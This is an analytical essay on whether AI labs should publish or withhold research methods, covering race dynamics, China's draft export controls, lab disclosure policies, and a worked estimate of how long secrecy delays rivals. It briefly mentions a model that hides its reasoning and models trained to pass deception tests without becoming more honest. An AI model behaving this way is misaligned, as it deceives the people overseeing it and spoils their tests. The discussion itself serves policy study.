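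Methods that developers publish long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness has little downside. But a company that plans to stop publishing at the critical moment can't use its present openness as a promise to share later.

Bostrom treated openness about capabilities, goals and plans separately from openness about code. The first kind gives governments and the public time to prepare, and they don't need the technical details to do so, but he was less sure how it would affect the race. He favoured openness about safety techniques almost without reservation, as long as it did not reveal too much else.

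A leader can also bargain with its unpublished methods. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader that has already published everything has no such discoveries to offer.

### Cheaper training helps both ends

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Pilz, Heim and Brown, explains why methods can spread without the leaders losing their lead. Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of training a model to a given level. The access effect is that more developers can reach that level, and the performance effect is that each developer, including the leaders, can reach a higher level with the money it already has.

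Suppose a model costs $100 million to train this year and training efficiency then triples. Next year the same model costs $33 million, so a developer with $40 million can build it. A developer with $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $3 billion this year. The larger developer still has 25 times as much effective compute as the smaller one, and is likely to be the first to reach any new capability, including a dangerous one.

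Pilz and colleagues put much of the responsibility on the largest developers because they will usually meet new risks first and can warn others. The time before smaller developers reach the same capability is a chance to prepare defences, and published methods shorten it. But some methods help only in very large training runs, so publishing them does little to help smaller developers catch up. A small developer may also end up nearly as good as a large one where extra computing power brings diminishing returns.

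The argument also shows that a race model with a single winner, such as Armstrong's, leaves out the harm that losing developers can do. A developer that arrives two years late has an AI system that can do whatever the leader's could do two years before, and there may be many such developers.

### How rivals responded to ChatGPT, R1 and Mythos

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had built a comparable system, LaMDA, by 2021 but had been cautious about releasing it. In January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release.

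This looks like the race to the bottom that the models predict, but leaked methods had little to do with it, because Google already had the know-how. ChatGPT's popularity showed how many people wanted such a product, which made losing the race worse for Google. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high for this reason even between competitors who don't hate each other. Google would have responded even if GPT-3's methods had been kept secret, though it might have done so later if ChatGPT had been kept off the market.

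DeepSeek's R1 revealed a method and showed how close a Chinese developer was to the leading developers. A week after its release, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with some newer models, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Earlier releases and shorter testing fit Armstrong's result for a short lead that everyone can see. It is hard to say how much of the change R1 caused, because OpenAI also had American rivals close behind.

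Anthropic hid the methods behind Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to the model, but announced what it could do. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the abilities of models like Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. The announcement gave defenders a reason to start repairing software, but it also showed competitors what was worth building. Even a developer that guards its methods can therefore speed up a race by describing its results.

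### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban some exports, such as AI systems that write and alter malicious code, and require licences for others. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists the thresholds for large models. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

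- at least 10²⁶ operations of computation
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the ten most capable models in the world

China's revised export controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also promised nearly automatic licences for developers who want to open-source AI technology. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs.

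The draft covers ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters, but not DeepSeek's top-ten V4-Pro, because DeepSeek has published the weights. It mainly restricts less public transfers, such as selling or licensing technology abroad, passing control of a company to foreigners, or installing an unpublished model on foreign computers. 荣 connects the draft to Manus, a start-up that developed its AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the deal in April.

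A government that only wanted to win a race would be unlikely to exempt publication, since that is the easiest way for a rival to learn a method. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep international exchange open, while analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mention preventing the outflow of core technologies. The exemption makes more sense for a country that is behind. Chinese developers give the American leaders little by publishing, and cheap, capable models have won them users abroad, a gain that models of a single-prize race leave out.

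If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, it will do little to slow diffusion through papers and open weights. It may slightly encourage that diffusion, since a company that publishes its work avoids the controls. The policy could still become stricter. AsiaOne cites July reports that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

### Whether a few months are enough

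Whether a lead is long enough depends on the work the leader needs to do and on who is behind. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to eight months, but OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability within 16 days of its announcement. A leader that stopped for Bostrom's six months would still be level with or slightly ahead of many open-weight developers, but it would fall well behind its closest American competitors unless they stopped too.

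Secrecy about methods adds little to the shorter of these leads. Hiding o1's method probably delayed DeepSeek by only a month or two, and OpenAI and Google continue their parallel work regardless of what Anthropic publishes. Secrecy may add more to a lead over developers with fewer chips, who are also harder to bring into an agreement because there are more of them.

A lead of a few months is enough for some useful work. One tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing, so a lead of that length can determine whether a developer finds a problem. But nobody can promise to solve an open research problem in that time, such as how to ensure that a system more capable than its developers does what they intend.

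Leading developers have sometimes delayed or restricted a release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after extensive safety testing. It had time for this because the next developer took almost another year to match the model. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access to Mythos Preview when a competitor was only days behind.

In Armstrong's model, a developer with a longer lead always takes more safety precautions, because it has no other use for the lead. Real companies can also use a lead to build the next AI model, as OpenAI did when it followed o1 with o3.

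## What a safety-minded lab gains and loses by holding results back

If a lab withholds a method that makes training three times as efficient, a rival without it ends up about five months behind where it would have been with the paper. That benefit lasts only until the rival gets the method some other way. Based on plausible guesses about how many other labs will find and publish it, the expected delay is a few weeks. In exchange, the lab gives up some outside help with safety research, some independent scrutiny and some recruits.

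### What MIRI, OpenAI and Anthropic decided

The strictest policy is in MIRI's *2018 update*. MIRI, which published the Szilard study, made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning it would keep new results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was working on basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a chosen task, and could not predict which insights would also help people build more capable systems. It thought some might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in each calculation and makes answers more reliable but no faster. MIRI would want to publish those widely. Others might be like probability theory, which can't sort photographs by itself but gave rise to machine learning. Those might speed up AI development, and it could take years to find out whether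 they did.

MIRI also expected secrecy to help its own research. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas that might have dangerous uses, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues and decide later whether outsiders should see it.

In 2018, when it was much more open than it is now, OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If developers hide their progress, OpenAI will have trouble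 telling when another project has reached that point.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer list, has no clause on publishing. In it, Altman calls the old concern about GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", though he credits that concern with leading OpenAI to release its models step by step.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) separates capabilities research, which makes models more capable, from research on making them safe or checking whether they are safe. Anthropic generally does not publish capabilities research, because it does not want to speed up AI progress. It also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and did not begin offering it to outsiders until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

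Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may have slowed its competitors for a few months. If it had launched Claude in June 2022, the scramble that ChatGPT set off at Google that winter might have started five months earlier, provided that a chatbot from a little-known company had caught on as ChatGPT did. Once ChatGPT was out, holding Claude back longer could hardly have slowed anyone.

### When safety and profit call for the same silence

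Any company would want to hide a method that cuts its training costs, whatever it thinks about AI risk. Anthropic's refusal to publish capabilities research is therefore weak evidence about its motives. The same is true of OpenAI's decision to withhold details of GPT-4, for which it gave both commercial and safety reasons, and of Anthropic's decision to redact evidence from METR's report because that evidence might help other developers.

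Decisions that put a company at a disadvantage are more informative. Anthropic gave up customers, and perhaps the lead in chatbots, by holding back Claude. In December 2026 it revealed how little compute most of its models had needed, although one of its founders expected the disclosure to weaken its competitive position. Even these decisions are not conclusive, because a reputation for caution can attract staff, regulators' goodwill and some customers.

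MIRI had no product to protect, so its motives for withholding results are easier to interpret. But one of the reasons it gave was convenient for its researchers, who would no longer feel pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience.

Safety research can also advance capabilities, so a lab can't decide what to publish just by sorting its work into those two categories. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Anthropic counts RLHF as safety research and acknowledges that it also generates economic value. A lab that publishes everything it classes as safety research can therefore speed up the race it is worried about.

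### The value of a threefold improvement

Suppose a lab discovers a method that triples effective compute. A rival without the method can still reach the same level by tripling its effective compute in other ways. At the long-run rate given earlier, a rival's effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. The delay is

months = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(rival's yearly growth)

which gives 12 × ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 4.9 months. Other assumptions give:

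| Gain from the insight | Rival grows 5-fold a year | 15-fold | 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.0 months | 1.2 months | 0.9 months |
| 3 times | 8.2 months | 4.9 months | 3.9 months |
| 10 times | 17.2 months | 10.2 months | 8.1 months |

A rival whose effective compute grows fivefold a year is buying more chips but not finding better methods. The 30-fold rate is fivefold growth in physical compute multiplied by Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency.

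Keeping the method secret for longer does not lengthen the delay. After three years of secrecy, the rival is still five months behind where it would have been. Once the rival learns the method, it needs only the time to train a new model with it.

Now suppose that five other labs eventually discover the same method, and that each of them publishes with probability 0.3, independently of the rest. The chance that it stays unpublished is

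0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

so the expected delay is 17% of 4.9 months, or about 25 days. This is the delay for a rival that relies on publications. The five labs that found the method themselves lose nothing more from the first lab's silence.

The example is not far-fetched. DeepMind's Chinchilla finding saved about as much, and staff at two other labs reportedly knew it before DeepMind published.

### Which guess matters most

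Changing one input at a time, while leaving the others at their original values, shows how much the 25 days depends on each:

| Input | Low and high values | Expected delay, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each finder publishes | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.15 to 2.9 |
| Number of other labs that find it | 10 and 2 | 0.14 to 2.4 |
| Gain from the insight | 1.3 and 10 times | 0.2 to 1.7 |
| Rival's yearly growth | 30-fold and 5-fold | 0.65 to 1.4 |

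Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends more on the number and habits of the other labs than on the size of the discovery. A lab should therefore spend less effort measuring the gain precisely and more finding out who else is working on the problem.

The ranges depend on how much each input varies, and the calculation leaves out leaks. If there is also a 50% chance that the rival discovers the method itself, hires someone who knows it or steals it, the expected delay falls to 12 days. On the other hand, labs probably don't decide independently. Suppose the whole field is equally likely to be secretive, with each lab publishing 10% of the time, or open, with each publishing 50% of the time. The average is still 30%, but the chance that all five stay silent rises from 17% to 31%.

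Timing matters too, because the other labs don't all find the method on the same day. If each finds it at a random moment over two years and either publishes at once or never, the benefit shrinks gradually:

| Months since the first discovery | Chance it is still unpublished | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.9 months |
| 6 | 68% | 3.3 months |
| 12 | 44% | 2.2 months |
| 24 | 17% | 0.8 months |

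Withholding a training method is thus worth most if AI becomes dangerous soon after the discovery. MIRI, however, thought publishing its theoretical work would do less harm if powerful AI was close, because there would be too little time for its ideas to influence how others built it. Both conclusions can be right, because a company can use a training method in its next model but may need years to turn a theory into anything practical.

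### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

The calculation so far includes only how a paper helps a dangerous rival, but other readers may use the same paper to protect people. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose weighing these effects by asking whether publication would help attackers or defenders more.

A paper helps an attacker only if they can use the knowledge in it and would not have had it otherwise. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who is in that zone depends on what the developer releases. An insight helps strong groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker groups, since strong ones can write their own from the paper, and weights help people who can't afford the training. Consistent with this, Chai Discovery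 matched AlphaFold 3 without its code.

For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same two questions. They also ask how many more people would work on a solution if they knew about the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

Software flaws do well on this test, because a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Locks do badly, as in 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often more like the locks. Criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to change.

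Automatic detectors offer only partial protection against fake articles. When the Grover team filtered out the ones its detector could catch, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They don't weigh the wider scientific and economic benefits of publishing, which could still outweigh the harm.

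Publishing a method for cheaper training gives defenders little they can use against a careless or hostile developer, while a company with plenty of chips can apply it at once. The case for publishing a test that detects deception in AI models is stronger, since few attackers need such a test. Publishing it still carries some risk, because developers could train their models to pass the test without making them more honest.

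Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ignore the possibility that somebody else will publish the same result, and instead ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This advice makes sense even though it seems to conflict with the payoff calculation, where the other labs' behaviour matters most. If another lab publishes, attackers and defenders both get the result, so that possibility reduces the harm and the benefit of the first lab's paper in roughly the same proportion and doesn't change which is larger.

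Keeping a method secret requires security, loses the lab some recruits and weakens scrutiny of its work. The lab bears these drawbacks whether or not another lab publishes, so when the chance of keeping the method secret is only 17%, even moderate drawbacks can outweigh the benefit. Six labs that all reason this way will publish a method that each would have preferred to keep secret, which is the outcome Shevlane and Dafoe want to avoid. Their rule works best when other labs can see the restraint and might copy it, as several did after GPT-2.

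### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in internet cryptography that both had come across while testing unreleased models. This is a case of coordinated restraint as well as multiple discovery. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so anyone with good enough models or mathematicians might find them. The companies acknowledged this, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs".

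Defenders can already switch to the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics without the same weaknesses, but switching is slow. The two companies had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. An organisation can switch without knowing how an attack works, whereas an attacker needs that knowledge to carry it out. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, the companies were right to announce the problem and withhold the method.

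Rivals still learned from the announcement that current AI models can find such weaknesses, and that there is no need to look for these particular ones in the post-quantum standards.

It is hard to say how long the secret will last. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best models on sale by three to eight months, and the models that made these discoveries were not on sale. If open-weight models caught up three to eight months after the announcement, that would be between March and August 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably have moved their critical systems by then, but many other organisations will not have finished. A model with the same general ability might still miss these flaws, and a government's codebreakers may have known about them for years.

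Anthropic had been more open in July. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos produced and Anthropic published. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was not yet a standard, and the other on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither let anyone break into systems people depend on, so publishing them carried much less risk.

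*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports on a joint statement that Fortune calls rare. Joint restraint makes secrecy more likely. If two labs each publish with probability 0.3, the chance that both stay silent is 49%, and a reliable agreement raises it to nearly 100%. An agreement that covers only part of the field achieves much less. In the example with five other labs, persuading one to stay silent raises the chance of secrecy from 17% to 24%, persuading three raises it to 49%, and persuading four raises it to 70%. The last lab to join makes the most difference, raising the chance from 70% to nearly 100%.

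Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. Competitors that agree on restraint among themselves take a legal risk. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint draws on the companies' own public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver. Rivals could more easily defend a decision to withhold attack methods than a standing agreement to hide cheaper ways of training models.

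### What secrecy costs safety research

When MIRI announced its policy, it listed the drawbacks. It expected more trouble hiring and assessing researchers, less feedback from outsiders, and more difficulty raising money, because donors would see less of its work. It also expected secrecy to take time and strain relationships. MIRI would be less able to help researchers elsewhere, but this did not worry it much, since few outsiders were working on the same questions or seemed to benefit from its papers.

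A leading AI company can't dismiss that last drawback so easily. Many outside researchers work on the same safety problems as the companies. Anthropic argues that some safety methods work only on large models and that some serious problems may appear only in very capable ones. If so, outsiders may be unable to reproduce a safety result that a company keeps to itself. Even if the company eventually publishes, the delay leaves others less time to build on the result, and they may have duplicated the work in the meantime.

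Some results help with both safety and capabilities, as RLHF did. Suppose that publishing such a result would bring a dangerous system five months closer but save outside safety researchers eight months of necessary work. Those researchers would gain three months overall. If publication saved them only two months of work, they would lose three months overall. Real estimates would be much rougher, but a lab still needs to consider how much a paper would help outside safety researchers as well as how much it would help rivals.

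### Trade secrets and outside evaluators

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company claims about its models. In September 2026 Amodei said external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

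The companies were particularly worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to a rival. Proposals included having company staff watch these evaluators at work and forbidding them from working inside two labs at once. Such a ban would make it harder for evaluators to compare companies' safety practices.

The conflict is hard to avoid because the same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. For example, an evaluator who wants to explain why a model hides its reasoning may have to describe how the company trained it. A person familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

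According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may disclose that the cuts were large.

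Letting evaluators say when large cuts have been made to a report is a useful compromise, because readers who can't see the missing evidence at least know to trust the report less. Companies could go further by adopting a contract Stan mentions, already in use at some labs, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

### Recruitment

Researchers who can't publish have less to show their next employer, which is why Szilard proposed extra pay for young physicists. MIRI expected this problem and planned to put more effort into hiring. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser, including the well-known programmer Edward Kmett, and predicts six to eight hires by the end of 2019. Secrecy did not prevent MIRI from hiring, but some of the three may have joined before the secrecy policy began, and nobody knows who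 was put off by it.

The largest AI companies can pay researchers enough to make up for lost publications. Universities and small non-profits usually can't, so secrecy hurts them more. But a safety-minded company may be especially keen to hire people who want their work to help the whole field, and those people may mind secrecy more than colleagues who came for the salary.

### The case for much tighter secrecy

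Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that American labs should guard their methods like military secrets. In *Lock down the labs*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that the secrets American labs would develop on the way to human-level AI could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He wrote that the United States was accepting great expense to make chips perhaps three times more expensive for Chinese labs, while letting methods worth just as much leak out.

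Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. These gains multiply, as Dubach explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year, before counting other improvements. At that rate, a 10- to 100-fold advantage is worth one to two years. Aschenbrenner considers that lead enough for a reasonable attempt at safety, whereas one or two months would leave no room for it.

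He thought the secrets could be protected. Thousands of people had access to them, but probably only dozens needed the key details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms protect ideas that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Defending them against a determined state would require government help, including vetted staff and isolated data centres, much like RAND's highest security level.

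Situational Awareness argues that even if such security slows research, the country is better off with progress at 90% of full speed than with progress that rivals immediately steal. A single lab would still be reluctant, since a 10% slowdown could make it fall behind its competitors.

The arithmetic supports this distinction. A lab that works 10% more slowly loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. If the other labs behave as in the earlier example, keeping a threefold improvement secret delays a rival by an expected 0.8 months, so the lab would need to make three such discoveries every two years to offset its own loss. That is about as much progress as the whole field makes when efficiency improves sixfold a year. But if every lab that finds the method keeps it secret, each threefold improvement delays the rival by the full 4.9 months, far more than the 1.2 months the lab loses each year.

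Events since 2024 have been mixed for Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected a few American labs to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked, yet by the end of 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were still only three to eight months behind. Leaks could explain this, but if the American agencies are right about distillation, Chinese companies learned a good deal as paying customers, which locking down research offices would not have stopped. His historical example is also weaker than he thought, because Germany lacked pure graphite as well as Fermi's measurement.

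*Peter Jordan's quick takes* raises a different objection, that better security could make the race to build human-level AI more intense. If anyone could steal any model, few would invest in training one because nobody would profit from it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build human-level AI might dominate everyone else, which would give them all a stronger reason to race.

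Jordan makes a fair point about incentives, but the first half of it doesn't describe the present. Companies spend billions of dollars on models that rivals partly copy within months, because customers pay for them in the meantime. Leaving models easy to steal would also give dangerous ones to people who never had to build them. The argument is stronger against protecting methods than against protecting the weights of a dangerous model.

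### The case for openness

Supporters of openness worry that successful secrecy could concentrate power. If one company had methods worth years of progress, the public would have to rely on that company's good judgment. Altman warns against leaving control of superintelligence to a few companies, although his remedy is to give people access to AI systems rather than to publish how they work. People with access to a model can benefit from it without knowing whether its developer is taking risks.

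Openness also helps outsiders learn what labs are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe, who are otherwise sympathetic to restraint, acknowledge that holding labs to account requires some of this transparency. A lab can provide much of it without publishing its training method, by disclosing what its models can do, what went wrong in tests and which precautions it takes, and by letting evaluators check the details in private. This gives rivals some information about the lab's progress, but helps them far less than publishing the method would.

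Another argument is that secrecy hinders honest researchers more than determined adversaries. In their statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies used her point to defend looking for weaknesses, but still refused to publish how they had found them. These positions are consistent as long as defenders can act on a warning that leaves out the method. If defenders need the method to repair the problem, the lab has to share it with them, at first perhaps only with those responsible for the repair.
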